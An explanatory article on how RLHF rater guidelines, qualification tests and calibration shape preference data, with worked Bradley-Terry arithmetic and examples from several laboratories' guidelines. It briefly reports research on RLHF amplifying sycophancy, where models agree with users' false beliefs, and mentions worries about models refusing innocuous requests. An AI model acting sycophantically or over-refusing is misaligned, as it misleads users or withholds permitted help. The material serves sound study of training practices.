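# How rater guidelines, tests and calibration shape what preference data teaches language models

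## How does a rater's choice become part of a model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. A person reads a prompt and two or more answers to it, and records which answer is better. These records are called preference data. Developers use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the language model to write answers that score higher. People paid to compare answers are called raters. Before using their choices, a developer usually tests the raters, gives them written guidelines on what makes an answer better, and calibrates them, which means bringing their judgements into line through practice, feedback or discussion.

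Researchers first applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, and later to models that summarise text. In 2022 OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a general-purpose assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They said the model had learned the preferences of a particular group of raters, who were influenced by their instructions, by the people who gave those instructions, and by the fact that rating was a paid job. They left to further study how much different instructions would change the raters' choices and then the model. That question is still open, and Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a 2026 course on RLHF, describes the link from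 guidelines to data to behaviour as largely unaudited.

### One comparison, from prompt to record

Developers first pre-train a language model on a large body of text, which teaches it to continue a passage but not to reliably answer a question. They then fine-tune it on example answers written by people. The InstructGPT team had about 13,000 prompts for this stage. Next, people compare the model's answers, because they find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains.

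Suppose a user asks whether two common medicines are safe to take together, and the language model writes two answers. Answer A covers the main risk and adds that the evidence on one point is uncertain. Answer B is the same but leaves out the caveat. A rater marks A as better.

The developer influences a rater's choice before the rater makes it. A qualification test determines who can rate, and the guidelines describe what "better" means, perhaps including how to weigh caution against directness. The rater may also have been corrected on similar pairs during calibration. After the rater chooses, the developer can still discard the record during filtering.

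Laboratories have selected and instructed raters very differently. OpenAI screened its raters, about 40 people, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic largely let raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, and did not select them by the quality of their labels. Raters marked how strongly they preferred an answer, and the researchers dropped every pair with the weakest preference and treated the rest alike.

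Commercial data collection has since become routine, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. The buyer and vendor agree on instructions that cover many corner cases and priorities. A small contract, worth around $500,000, might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. By week four or five, the data should visibly improve the model, though it does not always.

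The record of a rater's choice consists mainly of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that datasets open to outside analysis often include timestamps and sometimes rater identifiers, but rarely record the rater's workload or what the rater had seen before. If several raters judged the same pair, the developer has to combine their answers, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists as a separate step in its outline of the pipeline. Often there is only one rater, as in most InstructGPT comparisons, where the reason was cost. That rater ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so one person's reading of the guidelines could affect all 36.

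### From records to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers. Then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. If a share p of raters choose A, inverting the formula gives a fitted gap equal to the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p).

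The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, and a score means nothing by itself. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that the answers written by raters averaged zero.

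The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula a useful approximation, which seems fair. It reduces helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste to one number, and it assumes that this number stays fixed, although real preferences change with wording and context. Still, the formula can predict raters' choices well. Anthropic's researchers compared reward gaps with raters' actual choices in 2022 and found a very good match for a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. The predictions were slightly underconfident for a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) ran a similar check on newer reward models and found that those whose probabilities match outcomes also tend to pick the right answer more often, although the link is imperfect.

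### From scores to behaviour

No rater takes part in the last stage. The language model answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's training used about 31,000 prompts for this stage. Because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what raters judged, the language model can drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the model as it stood before this stage. They maximise the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between the two models, where β is the penalty weight.

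This problem has an exact solution on paper. The ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(score / β)

and so the odds of A against B are the original odds multiplied by e^(reward gap / β). Dividing by a small β makes small gaps large.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged this solution to replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula with the language model's probabilities relative to those of the original model. Developers can then train the language model directly on the same chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

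### A worked example

In the example of the two medicines, if 55% of raters choose A, the answer with the caveat, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. If the developer then adds a guideline asking raters to reward honest uncertainty, as OpenAI's instructions did, and the share rises to 75%, the gap grows to ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. Both shares are invented.

If the two answers are equally likely before training and the penalty weight, β, is 0.1, the ideal trained model favours A by e^(0.20/0.1), or 7.4 to 1, under the old guidelines and by about 59,000 to 1 under the new ones. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a shortcut to the same figures, which is to raise each answer's share of raters to the power 1/β and take the ratio. Under the new guidelines A's share is three times B's, so the ratio is three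 to the tenth power. The paper puts the usual penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.1, and smaller weights would exaggerate the raters' preference even more than in this example.

| Raters choosing A | Fitted reward gap | Odds of A, penalty weight 1 | Odds of A, penalty weight 0.1 | How often the ideal model gives A, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.13 to 1 | 12% |
| 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
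| 53% | 0.12 | 1.1 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 3 to 1 | 59,000 to 1 | 99.998% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 to 1 | 1,050,000 to 1 | 99.9999% |

With a penalty weight of 1, the model would reproduce the raters' split. At 0.1, it nearly erases the minority preference. A large change in the odds can make little difference to what users see. Raising the share of raters who prefer A from 55% to 75% multiplies the odds by about 8,000, but takes A only from 88% of answers to practically all of them. A guideline that moved raters from 45% to 55% would take A from 12% to 88%. On this arithmetic, guidelines most affect a model's visible behaviour where raters are close to evenly split, and a developer is least likely to notice a change on those pairs.

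The 53% row comes from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who are concerned with raters under strain. If strain affects a fifth of all judgements and shifts each by 15 percentage points, the whole dataset shifts by three percentage points. Collecting more labels does not help, because the shift is in one direction and does not average out. The same reasoning should apply to guidelines, which reach every rater at once.

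Some developers also use the reward model to choose among answers. The language model writes several, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Anthropic's team most often generated 16. Only the order of the scores matters, so a change from 55% to 75% would have no effect because A already ranked first, while a change from 45% to 55% would change the winner almost every time.

All these figures assume that the reward model fits the raters' shares exactly and that training reaches the ideal solution, and neither holds in practice. A single reward model is fitted to many thousands of pairs, and it leaves some error on each. When only one rater judges each pair, the data contain no shares such as 75%, so the reward model has to infer them from similar pairs. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of those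 made by other raters.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) notes that the usual optimisation algorithms approximate the ideal only when a sufficiently flexible model is trained nearly to convergence. However, Anthropic's team found that its reward models failed in significant ways once training pushed scores far above the range in which the team had checked them. A real model also chooses among a vast number of possible answers, and the result depends on how likely the original model was to give each one. If the original model had written A once for every million times it wrote B, the 75% share would raise A only to about one answer in 18.

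There is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, and proved that optimisation makes a trait more common when that trait is correlated with high reward among the original model's answers. They also found drift in every configuration they tested. In their analysis, optimisation amplifies a bias already in the learned reward, and that bias comes from the raters' choices. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) reports a related result, that minority preferences disappeared after training in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the size of the effect they describe has not yet been measured in production systems.

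### Agreement, kappa and what they leave out

Developers who check their raters usually start by measuring the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters, or a rater and a researcher, choose the same answer. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. At Anthropic, researchers and raters agreed on about 63% of items.

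Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so these figures flatter the raters. Kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. If raters face two options and choose each equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so 72% agreement gives a kappa of (0.72 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.44. Anthropic's 63% agreement gives 0.26. Chance agreement is higher when raters favor one option. If they call nine answers in ten harmless, two raters would agree 82% of the time by chance, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17.

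Agreement between raters also limits how well a reward model can predict their choices. If two raters agree 72.6% of the time, even a model that always predicted the majority view would match an individual rater's choice only 73% to 84% of the time. The figure is 73% if all the disagreement is in toss-up pairs, which would then make up about 55% of the total, and 84% if it is spread evenly over every pair. The 72.4% accuracy of InstructGPT's reward model may therefore have been close to the best possible or well below it, and the published figures are not enough to tell which. Many projects publish less. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers that found no agreement statistics in most of their methods sections.

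Kappa measures reliability, which is whether judgements repeat. High reliability does not show validity, which is whether the judgements measure what they are meant to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That rater may pass every consistency check for months, even though the developer wanted "helpful" to include emotional support. A whole team can share such a reading and agree closely. Raters will also agree closely if they all reward web links without opening them. Anthropic told its raters that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers with links that did not work.

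In the table above, a team that chooses A 45% of the time and a team that chooses it 55% of the time have the same internal agreement rate, 50.5%, but the ideal models trained on their choices behave in opposite ways. For the same reason, a rise in kappa after new guidelines or a calibration session could mean either that the raters see quality more clearly or that they have picked up a common cue.

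Checking raters for consistency is useful. When Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed two public datasets and removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those raters' errors evidently leaned in particular directions rather than adding only random noise. But a consistency check cannot show whether the remaining raters were right.

### What human preferences still do in 2026

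For some tasks, developers no longer need raters' opinions. A program can check a mathematical answer or run code against tests, and the result serves as the reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports using only such rewards in reinforcement learning, with no trained reward model, because every prompt in the training set had a clear programmatic check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that this approach does not extend to tasks where correctness is hard or impossible to verify. It still takes judgement to decide whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is too blunt.

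For that kind of work, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names two dominant sources of supervision, preferences and rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer. Preferences and rubrics can each come from people or from AI raters, which are language models that judge in a person's place. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers still depend heavily on human feedback and disclose little about the process. Lambert says nobody outside the laboratories knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models.

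Human comparisons also have newer uses. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a separate rubric for each long research report. General rubrics written by people did little better than chance at predicting which report readers preferred, while the question-specific ones did much better. Comparisons are also used to evaluate finished models. Arena, a company that grew out of a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026.

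Other developers rely on preferences that someone else collected. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes a stage of reinforcement learning against another group's openly released reward model, with no new human labels. Its prompts came from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, but the training did not use the raters' choices in that dataset. A team working this way writes no guidelines and tests no raters, so the model it trains inherits whatever standards went into the borrowed reward model.

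## What do guidelines tell raters, and what do they leave open?

Under prescriptive guidelines, raters apply the developer's rule even if they disagree with it, while under descriptive guidelines they give their own view. For the question about the two medicines, a prescriptive guideline might require any answer on drug safety to mention uncertainty. A rater who prefers the shorter answer, B, would still have to choose A, but should choose B under a descriptive guideline.

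Disagreement between raters means different things under prescriptive and descriptive guidelines. Under prescriptive guidelines, raters apply the same rule, so if two of them choose differently, one has made a mistake or the rule is unclear, and the developer can correct the rater or rewrite the rule. This suits a company that wants its product to follow one policy. Under descriptive guidelines, raters give their own views, which is useful to someone who wants to know what different users like. Their disagreement is information about people, and correcting it would remove what the developer wanted to collect. Most of the guidelines that outsiders can read mix the two approaches.

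### OpenAI's rules for InstructGPT

OpenAI published long excerpts from the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation, in which raters judged the answers of finished models. Raters had to check whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless.

Under the guidelines, a helpful answer follows the user's intention. It uses clear language, answers the question the user meant to ask, does not ramble, and asks for clarification if the request is too confusing. It does not assume that "football" means American football. A truthful answer is accurate and does not mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the premise. Replying "It's not totally clear" counts as a failure, so raters could not treat every expression of doubt as honest. A harmless answer does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, the environment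 or important institutions. Bad real-world advice also counts as harm.

These criteria can conflict, so OpenAI gave raters a rule for trade-offs. On most tasks, they should prefer the more truthful and harmless answer to the more helpful one. They should prefer the more helpful answer only if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a high-stakes domain such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. If two answers are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, raters should rank the one more likely to harm the user lower, or mark a tie if the task does not make clear which one that is.

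For the two medicines, the rule works fairly well. Medical advice is a high-stakes domain, so the exception cannot apply, and the rater should choose A if they think leaving out the caveat makes B misleading. If the question were about watering houseplants, the rater would have to decide whether a shorter answer was "much" more helpful and "slightly" less truthful, and OpenAI's excerpt sets no threshold for either. The document is mostly prescriptive, but it includes two descriptive instructions. For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help them, and it ended by telling them to use their "best judgment".

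Raters also had to work out what users wanted, and they marked about 8% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as ambiguous.

A separate set of instructions, for a test of toxic language, used a scale from 0 to 2 for how naturally a text continued, but defined the scores 1, 4 and 7. It also gave a toxicity score of 1 to text that "could be considered toxic by some people". To use that score, raters had to guess how others would react instead of applying a rule or giving their own view.

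### Opposite priorities in training and evaluation

OpenAI used that order of priorities only for the final evaluation. It told raters labelling the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, so the reward model learned from labels based on different priorities from those OpenAI used to judge the resulting language model.

For many pairs this makes no difference, because the same answer is both more helpful and more truthful. The order matters when a user asks for something harmful and one answer complies, or when one answer is more useful but less accurate. For those pairs, a rater who followed both sets of instructions could pick one answer in training and the other in evaluation.

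The reversal was deliberate. OpenAI was exploring ways to put truthfulness and harmlessness first during training, mainly by teaching the model to refuse some requests. But OpenAI thought developers would probably want to adjust what the model refused, because applications carry different levels of risk. It also worried that a model trained to refuse might turn down innocuous requests.

Even so, the reversal makes the evaluation harder to interpret. If the model gave a helpful but harmful answer, the raters might have ignored their guidelines, the reward model might have learned them badly, or the training might have followed them exactly. Measuring the reversal's effect would require training a second model on labels collected under the evaluation order.

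OpenAI also changed the instructions during the project. It gave raters feedback, amended confusing or inconsistent passages, and came to understand better what it wanted to measure. The preference data therefore mix judgements made under several versions of the guidelines.

### Nvidia's checklist

Nvidia's guidelines are more detailed, and they avoid many of the hardest conflicts by excluding the tasks that raise them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published them in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Before rating, raters check each task against a list of flags, and a single flag ends the task. The flags cover personal information, copyrighted text, unsafe content, answers longer than 2,000 words, events after July 2024, and advice on medical, legal, financial or insurance matters. They apply whatever the user's purpose, so raters must flag even a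 novelist's question about how a fictional prisoner could build a bomb.

Under these guidelines, Nvidia's raters would not compare answers to the question about the two medicines, whereas OpenAI gave its raters a rule for high-stakes advice. A reward model trained only on Nvidia's data would have to extrapolate from other subjects to score answers to such a question.

If a task passes, the rater scores each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and ticks boxes for particular faults, such as an unwarranted refusal. Nvidia describes the levels in words. For correctness, a mostly accurate answer that lacks a little information gets a 4, and one that mixes correct and incorrect information gets a 3.

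Some instructions are very specific, such as Nvidia's rule for scoring outdated answers. Suppose a user asks how many times Spain has won the European football championship, and the model answers three. Spain won a fourth title in July 2024, so the rater must mark the answer as outdated and lower its correctness score. If the answer includes a caveat that its information dates from July 2021, the rater still marks it as outdated but does not lower the score.

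The rater then explains each helpfulness score in two to ten sentences. Next, the rater chooses one of six preference levels, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and briefly justifies the choice. Raters can also declare both answers invalid. They may use a search engine but not an AI system.

The guidelines still leave raters a good deal of discretion. The scales for complexity and verbosity describe both ends without ranking one above the other, and a rater who finds one answer clearer and the other more complete still has to weigh the two. Raters at different vendors also used the preference scale differently. Judgements on general, scientific and coding tasks, all from raters at Scale AI, clustered around a clear preference for one answer, while those on multilingual tasks, from raters at Translated, clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspected that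 Scale AI might be training its raters, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgements. They also noted that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave less difference between the answers.

### Asking raters for their own view

In 2022, Anthropic relied on its raters' own intuitions because its researchers hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would bring as much benefit for the effort as a smaller dataset checked and filtered more intensively (quoted in Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, 2025).

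Anthropic's instructions were descriptive, but its dataset is a poor record of any rater's views. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which compares datasets, reports that only one rater judged each prompt and that the public data do not show which choices came from the same rater. If two similar pairs of responses have opposite labels, an outsider cannot tell whether two people disagreed or one person was careless.

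Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built the Community Alignment dataset to keep such differences visible. They hired 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose the answer they preferred from a set of four. Some prompts were fixed, and the raters wrote others. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how their opinions divide. The raters also explained 44% of their choices. One rater liked an answer for its "measured advice" and for recognising that children develop at their own pace.

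The team put all raters through a training phase, tested their attention and audited their explanations. Checks like these can show whether a rater has read the answers while leaving the rater free to prefer either one, so they are compatible with descriptive guidelines, unlike a gold question with a single correct preference.

Even with a completely open instruction, raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues gave everyday prompts to 15,000 people in the same five countries, with answers selected to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models favoured secular values and self-expression over tradition and over economic and physical security. The models matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model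 wrote four answers to a prompt in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values.

A rater who wanted such an answer could not have chosen it. The team then asked a model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, which raised the figure to 60%. To test whether this affected training, they had GPT-4o choose answers in place of raters, according to a given set of values. Models fine-tuned on the usual answers beat the original models on those values about as often as chance. Models fine-tuned on the more diverse answers won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, so these figures compare the two ways of generating answers and do not measure how well the models would please real people.

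### OpenAI's guides for ChatGPT reviewers

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors for Project Lily, to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge possible answers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked internal material, including instruction guides, Slack channels and the rating system. According to one guide, an excellent response shows an understanding of what the user wants, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

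A contractor reads the conversation, and sometimes a summary of the user's earlier activity, then summarises what the user seems to be asking for, and finally rates and critiques a set of answers. The contractor's summary should help with ambiguous prompts, because it makes the contractor commit to an interpretation of the request before judging the answers. It also records that interpretation, which a choice between A and B does not.

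Two of Project Lily's aims are to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and to stop it from describing itself as human. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which draws on the 404 Media report, explains that ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but may not begin a sentence with "as a chef" or claim to know what an experience is like. Contractors also look for condescension, emojis and excessive "AI-speak".

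The rule against human-like phrases is specific and easy to apply, but "appropriately warm" is much harder to judge. When a user describes a bereavement, a response that says "I know what that's like" breaks the rule, but the contractor still has to decide how much sympathy is appropriate and when it becomes flattery. One reviewer said that the rules constantly changed and often clashed with each other.

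The guides also ask for accurate assistance, but Tech Times UK reports that the contractors do not grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. Other teams may check accuracy. If a Project Lily contractor compared the two answers about medicines, the missing caveat would probably not count as an obvious mistake, and the contractor might choose an answer based on style.

It is unclear how directly these ratings affect ChatGPT. Cox describes them as a way to improve its answers, while Tech Times UK calls the work evaluation. The ratings would shape the next version directly if they train a reward model, but if they are used only for evaluation, they would shape it through what OpenAI's staff decide.

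### Do raters work from the published principles?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave, but these are not necessarily the guidelines their raters use. The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) said the company intended researchers and raters to use the document as guidelines when creating data for RLHF. OpenAI had not yet used it in that form, although it had based parts of it on earlier RLHF documentation. It was also working on ways for models to learn directly from the document, which would bypass the raters.

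That was a statement of intent and does not show what raters have received since. In October 2025, OpenAI said in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed a newer version in November 2026 and found it similar in philosophy and practice to the old one. He complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and do not teach what to do in difficult cases. If raters work from the document, that is a serious weakness, because difficult cases are where they most need guidance. Both the Model Spec and the Project Lily guides deal with sycophancy, so one may derive from the other, but that is only an inference.

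Anthropic used its constitution, at least in an earlier version, as guidelines for an AI rater. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that the model drew one principle each time it revised an answer or judged which of two was better. It was given every principle many times during training but did not consider them all together. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review, but the confirmation does not show what instructions the reviewers follow.

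Raters hired through a vendor may also work from the vendor's own rules rather than directly from a laboratory's principles. Futurism reported that the magazine Inc. had uncovered safety guidelines from Surge AI, a company that hires contractors to train commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude. The guidelines, last updated in July 2024, cover medical advice, hate speech, violence and sexually explicit content. Their existence does not show that Anthropic wrote them or that they applied to work on Claude.

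### Measuring discretion

All these guidelines leave raters some discretion, and Buyl and colleagues have tried to measure how much. They define discretion as the latitude that raters have to judge which answers are "better" or "safer". Their method starts with a list of principles. For each pair of answers, they ask which answer each principle favours, if either, and there are three possible results:

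- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. The rater has no legitimate discretion.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different answers. The rater has to decide which principle matters more.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer. The rater can choose freely, and the principles cannot explain the choice.

Suppose one principle is to be helpful and another is to refer people to experts. The two conflict if one answer to a medical question is "Take an aspirin" and the other is "See a doctor".

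Rewriting the principles cannot easily remove this discretion. Adding principles leaves fewer pairs that no principle decides, but probably creates more conflicts between principles. Making the principles narrower reduces conflicts but leaves more such pairs. Nvidia's flags avoid the need for discretion by removing whole categories of pairs, but this leaves the data with no judgements about them.

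From these categories the researchers derive two measures of how raters use their discretion. The first, arbitrariness, is the share of consensus pairs on which the rater chose the answer that the principles opposed:

arbitrariness = choices against the consensus / all choices on consensus pairs

The second concerns conflicts between principles. For each pair of principles, the researchers count how often raters side with each one when the two favor different answers. They then fit the Bradley-Terry formula to these counts, with principles competing in place of answers, and rank the principles by the resulting weights. To compare a model with the human raters, they calculate the share of pairs of principles that the two rank in opposite order. Identical rankings score 0%, reversed rankings score 100%, and unrelated rankings would score about 50% on average.

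They applied the method to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset on safety. Neither came with a full list of the principles behind it, so they used 21 from *Collective Constitutional AI*, an earlier project that gathered principles from the public. GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of answer pairs, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference.

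Human raters went against the consensus on 28.9% of the relevant pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the PKU data. When principles conflicted, none prevailed every time, but Anthropic's raters most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, which makes sense in data collected to reduce harm.

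The priorities behind raters' choices also depended on the question they answered. The PKU dataset records separately which answer is more helpful, which is safer, and which is preferred overall. The order of priorities behind the overall preferences differed by 25.6% from the order behind the helpfulness choices and by 32.1% from the order behind the safety choices.

Buyl and colleagues say the process leaves too much discretion and compare it to a "kangaroo court". Judges also have to weigh principles, but they work with precedents, give reasons and can have their decisions reviewed, while a rater may record only a choice. The comparison fits Anthropic's 2022 data better than Nvidia's or Meta's, where raters wrote down at least some of their reasons.

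The word "arbitrary" is also too strong for the 28.9%, which is better understood as the rate at which raters' choices went against one plausible set of principles, as GPT-4o applied them. Anthropic's raters never saw the 21 principles, so they broke no rule by going against them. A single principle is enough for a consensus if the other 20 favor neither response, and GPT-4o may have misjudged that one. GPT-4o itself scored below 1% on the test because it was being compared with its own verdicts, which shows how much the score depends on the judge.

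The researchers then asked whether models trained on these choices acquire the same priorities. They trained reward models on each dataset and used these reward models to train two language models, Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B. They also tested three existing models that were commercial or openly released.

| Who or what chose | Against the consensus, Anthropic data | Against the consensus, PKU data | Difference from human priorities, Anthropic data | Difference from human priorities, PKU data |
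|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model built on Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
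| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |

The reward models copied the raters' priorities fairly closely. They ranked only 14% to 21% of pairs of principles in a different order than the raters did, although nobody had given either group a list of priorities. A reward model can therefore learn much of how raters use their discretion from their choices alone.

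The language models' priorities were far from the raters' before RLHF and no closer afterwards, and the small changes were within the margin of error. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to pass human discretion on to a language model.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker. Reward models are trained to compare answers, and the researchers tested them on that same task. RLHF trains a language model to write answers, but the researchers tested the language models by showing them two answers and asking which was better. They did this because the probability a model assigns to an answer it would rarely write may be unreliable. But a model could learn to write the kind of answer raters prefer without getting any better at judging other answers.

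Some of the results also suggest that the smaller models struggled with the test itself. Llama-3 went against the consensus on about two-thirds of the pairs in Anthropic's data, which is worse than chance. Before any RLHF, Mistral did so on 8% of pairs in one dataset and 59% in the other. The scores of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are weak evidence of whether RLHF passes on priorities, because the researchers did not train those models on either dataset. A more direct test would compare the answers a model writes before and after RLHF and check which principles they favour.

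## Whom do qualification tests let in?

Guidelines leave raters some discretion, and a developer can influence how they use it by choosing who the raters are. A qualification test can measure subject knowledge, carefulness, or agreement with the developer, and many tests measure a combination of these.

In the medicines example, a developer could test candidates' knowledge by asking whether the two drugs interact, which a pharmacist can look up. It could test their care by pairing a sensible answer with one about a completely different drug, since anyone who reads both will choose correctly. It could test their agreement by showing them answers A and B and marking them on whether they pick the one it prefers.

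Suppose the expected answer is A, the one with the caveat. A candidate who skims or knows nothing about medicines may choose B. But a good pharmacist may also choose B, because in their experience vague warnings make patients stop taking drugs they need. All three candidates lose the same mark, so a test of agreement selects for values as well as skill.

A test of agreement suits prescriptive guidelines but defeats the purpose of descriptive ones. When guidelines call for raters' best judgment, the test affects whose judgment the data reflects.

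Zhang and colleagues wanted raters' own views for the Community Alignment dataset, so they tested whether raters were careful. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase. A group of 500 raters from one country and language could start the main work only after it had collectively passed at least 85% of these tests.

### OpenAI's four criteria

OpenAI found InstructGPT's raters through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Some prompts dealt with controversial subjects, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who were alert to harmful text and to what different demographic groups might prefer. They judged candidates on four criteria:

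1. Agreement on sensitive text. The researchers flagged sensitive prompts and answers themselves, then measured how often a candidate flagged the same ones.
2. Agreement on rankings. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels.
3. Writing. Candidates answered a few sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced reply, and the researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7.
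4. Self-assessment. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and on rankings, and 6 out of 7 for writing. The self-assessment was subjective, so the team made the final selection by its own judgement, using anonymised data.

Flagging, ranking and writing all depend on the researchers' opinions. They counted text as sensitive if it could provoke strong negative feelings, including political and judgemental text. People with different politics will flag different sentences. But candidates had detailed instructions for a labelling task, so their scores partly reflected how well they followed them.

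The self-assessment could instead bring in people who know groups that the researchers do not. OpenAI said it could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which groups they could judge for and tried to assemble a team that covered many groups. The answers measure a candidate's confidence, which may differ from their ability.

A cutoff of 75% agreement on rankings is demanding. Researchers comparing summaries for an earlier OpenAI project agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ranking answers to general prompts is a different task, but if researchers agree about as often on it, candidates had to agree with researchers at least as often as researchers agree with one another.

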